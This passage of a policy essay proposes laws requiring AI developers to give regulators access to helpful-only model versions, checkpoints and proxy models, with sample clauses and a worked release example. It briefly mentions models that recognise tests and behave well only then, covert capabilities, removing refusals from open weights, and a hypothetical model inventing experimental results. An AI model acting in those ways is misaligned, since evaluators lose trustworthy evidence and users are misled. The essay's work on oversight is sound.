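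Supporters of a mandate can reasonably answer that regulators build expertise once they have a duty to use it. AISI has shown that a public body can run demanding tests, although its July incident showed how badly such tests can go wrong. But a regulator with few testers gains little from a long list of required versions. It should require the helpful-only version first and add others as its staff grows.

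Money and staff wouldn't solve every problem, because the science of testing is also immature. Jake Taylor, who set up the US testing centre and now runs an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that the ability to check AI systems is falling further behind their capabilities. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make outside evaluators' results useful now that companies have promised them access. A test result is good evidence of safety only if a dangerous model would probably have produced a different one. If a model recognises the test and behaves well, or a helpful-only version has lost some of its ability, an evaluator with full access can still learn very little.

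METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report illustrates the gap. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from the company's own report. A helpful-only version could have helped them check the claims about capabilities, but not the claims about the models' inclinations.

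METR had much deeper access for its next study, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the evaluators share their main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

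A law can let the regulator read everything without redactions, but it can't make ambiguous evidence clear. This is a reason to require special model versions only for questions that a test can answer.

### Four legal forms

| Form | What the developer must do | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Supply every version on the list | Easy to enforce | Goes out of date |
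| Reasoned request | Supply a version when the regulator explains why it needs it | Fits the particular model | Comes too late for deleted versions |
| Safety claim | Prove a stated claim by any adequate means | Lets the developer find the cheapest good test | Depends on how the developer words the claim |
| Voluntary agreement | Keep its promises | Needs no new law | Either side can withdraw |

With a fixed list of required versions, developers know early what to prepare, and anyone can check whether they supplied it. But the list would not cover new kinds of version, such as models with removable knowledge modules, and it would require versions that make no difference to a particular decision. The list should therefore be very short.

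The European Commission's access power and the rules for smart-card samples both rely on reasoned requests. Such requests avoid unnecessary work, and a court can check the reasons, but they depend heavily on the regulator's judgement. An inexperienced agency might ask for the wrong version, and one under political pressure might burden some companies and spare others. Publishing the reasons after the test would make that easier to detect.

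Under the third form, a developer might claim that its model can't give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and then choose how to prove it, much as a drug company chooses what to compare its drug with. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around verifying or falsifying such claims. Anthropic already argues in roughly this way. Its *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment, the first of which is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. An evaluator could try to disprove that claim with the brief fine-tuning described earlier.

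This form also removes the incentive to avoid making a helpful-only version. A developer whose model refuses every dangerous question will find it hard to prove that the model couldn't answer them, so it has a reason to make one. Deciding what counts as adequate proof is difficult. The regulator may conclude, as METR did, that a claim is probably true but that the argument for it is poor. The law should then treat the claim as unproved and require the developer to keep the safeguards it would need if the claim were false.

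Voluntary agreements are quick, and they can go further than a legislature would. For example, no law gave METR's staff their access inside Anthropic. But the terms are hard to enforce. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a White House accord on AI safety that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. President Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). By early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

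To make voluntary evaluation credible, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter signed by more than 100 people, calls for evaluators that have full editorial control, do no other significant business with the developers and receive no payment that depends on their findings. A company that accepts these conditions voluntarily can later drop them, so a legislature that agrees with them should write them into law.

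The best arrangement combines the first three forms. The main rule should require developers of highly capable models to prove their safety claims. If the proof is inadequate, the regulator should be able to request a particular version, giving its reasons. Developers should have to supply without a request only what can't wait for one, which is a short list of an existing helpful-only version and the checkpoints the developer would otherwise delete. Voluntary agreements can fill the gap until the law takes effect and cover work inside the company that is hard to define in a statute.

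### Open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users and regulators can train away the model's refusals. This is particularly useful to a regulator when the developer is abroad and ignores requests, because the regulator can still test what the model can do and warn others.

For open-weight models, the law has to treat publishing the weights as release and require every test and appeal to finish beforehand, because nobody can recall the weights once they are published. The regulator should also give no credit for classifier safeguards, because users can run the model without them. A safety claim has to hold after a capable attacker has modified the model.

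The law also has to define who counts as the developer. Many people may fine-tune a published model, and most of them could not carry out a full risk assessment. The duties should normally stay with the company that trained the original model. Someone who modifies it should take on those duties only if the further training substantially increases a dangerous ability.

### Sample clauses

In these clauses, a "covered model" is one that takes more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or one the regulator has designated in writing because tests suggest it could seriously help with an attack. The tribunal is independent of the regulator.

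The clause on sharing allows 20 working days for a full evaluation and five for the evaluator's report.

> A developer that holds a helpful-only version of a covered model must give an approved evaluator access to it at least 25 working days before release. The regulator may request any other existing version by explaining in writing what it expects to learn, and the developer must supply it within ten working days. The regulator must grant an exemption if other evidence answers the same question. The developer may appeal within five working days of a request or a refused exemption. The tribunal must rule within ten more working days, and the developer may not release the model before then.

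The clause on keeping versions refers to a schedule like the one suggested earlier.

> A developer must keep the versions listed in the attached schedule from the day it starts training a covered model. It must register the hash of each one within five working days of saving it. It may delete a version early if the regulator agrees that keeping it has become unsafe. If the regulator refuses, the developer may appeal within ten working days and must keep the version until the tribunal rules.

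The clause requiring developers to make special versions needs the strictest conditions. Its cost limit rules out a full training run, and a developer can avoid the order by accepting the worst possible test result.

> If existing evidence cannot settle a decision about a covered model's release or safeguards, the regulator may order the developer to make a helpful-only version within 20 working days or a set of smaller proxy models within 90. The order must name the decision, and complying with it may not cost more than a tenth of what the final training run cost. The developer is exempt if it accepts that the model has the ability being tested and applies its strictest safeguards. It may appeal within ten working days. It may not release the model until it has complied, claimed the exemption or won its appeal.

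### One release under all three clauses

Suppose a company trains a model called Heron with 1.2×10²⁶ operations. The company filters virology papers out of the training data and claims this makes its strictest biology safeguards unnecessary. It plans to release Heron the day its eight weeks of post-training end.

The sharing clause sets a deadline five weeks before release, so the company makes a helpful-only version from the checkpoint at the end of week three. Evaluators find this version poor at planning laboratory work. Over the next five weeks, the company trains Heron on long scientific tasks, and the model gets much better at them. The company has obeyed the clause, but the reassuring result applies to a weaker model than the one customers will get. An earlier deadline would widen this gap. The clause should also require a helpful-only version of the release candidate and a repeat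 of the most important tests, even if that delays release by a week or two.

The sharing clause would have failed in a different way if the company had never made a helpful-only version, because the company would have had nothing to share. The regulator would then have needed the creation clause. The sharing clause also doesn't help if the company's home government asks it to withhold Heron. The regulator can block the release in its own country, but it still can't test the model.

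At the end of week three, the regulator also orders proxy models to test whether the virology filter works. The company has 90 working days, or 18 weeks, so complying could delay the release by 13 weeks. It chooses the exemption instead, accepts that Heron may contain dangerous virology knowledge and turns on its strictest safeguards. This is sensible while Heron stays on the company's servers. Six months later, the company publishes the weights, so the classifiers no longer protect anyone, and nobody has tested whether the filter works. The exemption should therefore end when the developer decides to weaken the safeguards or publish the weights, and the developer should have to complete the experiment before doing either.

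Seven months after the original release, customers discover that Heron sometimes invents experimental results. The company has kept its weekly checkpoints, and investigators find that the behavior first appeared in week five. Most of that week's training examples came from another of the company's models. The retention clause didn't cover that model because it wasn't a version of Heron, and the company has since deleted it, so investigators can't test whether it also invented results.

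The legislature could extend the clause to every model that generates training data, but developers sometimes use other companies' models and can't keep copies of them. Requiring the developer to keep the generated examples would be more practical. Investigators could then repeat the training from the week-four checkpoint without those examples and see whether the habit still appears.
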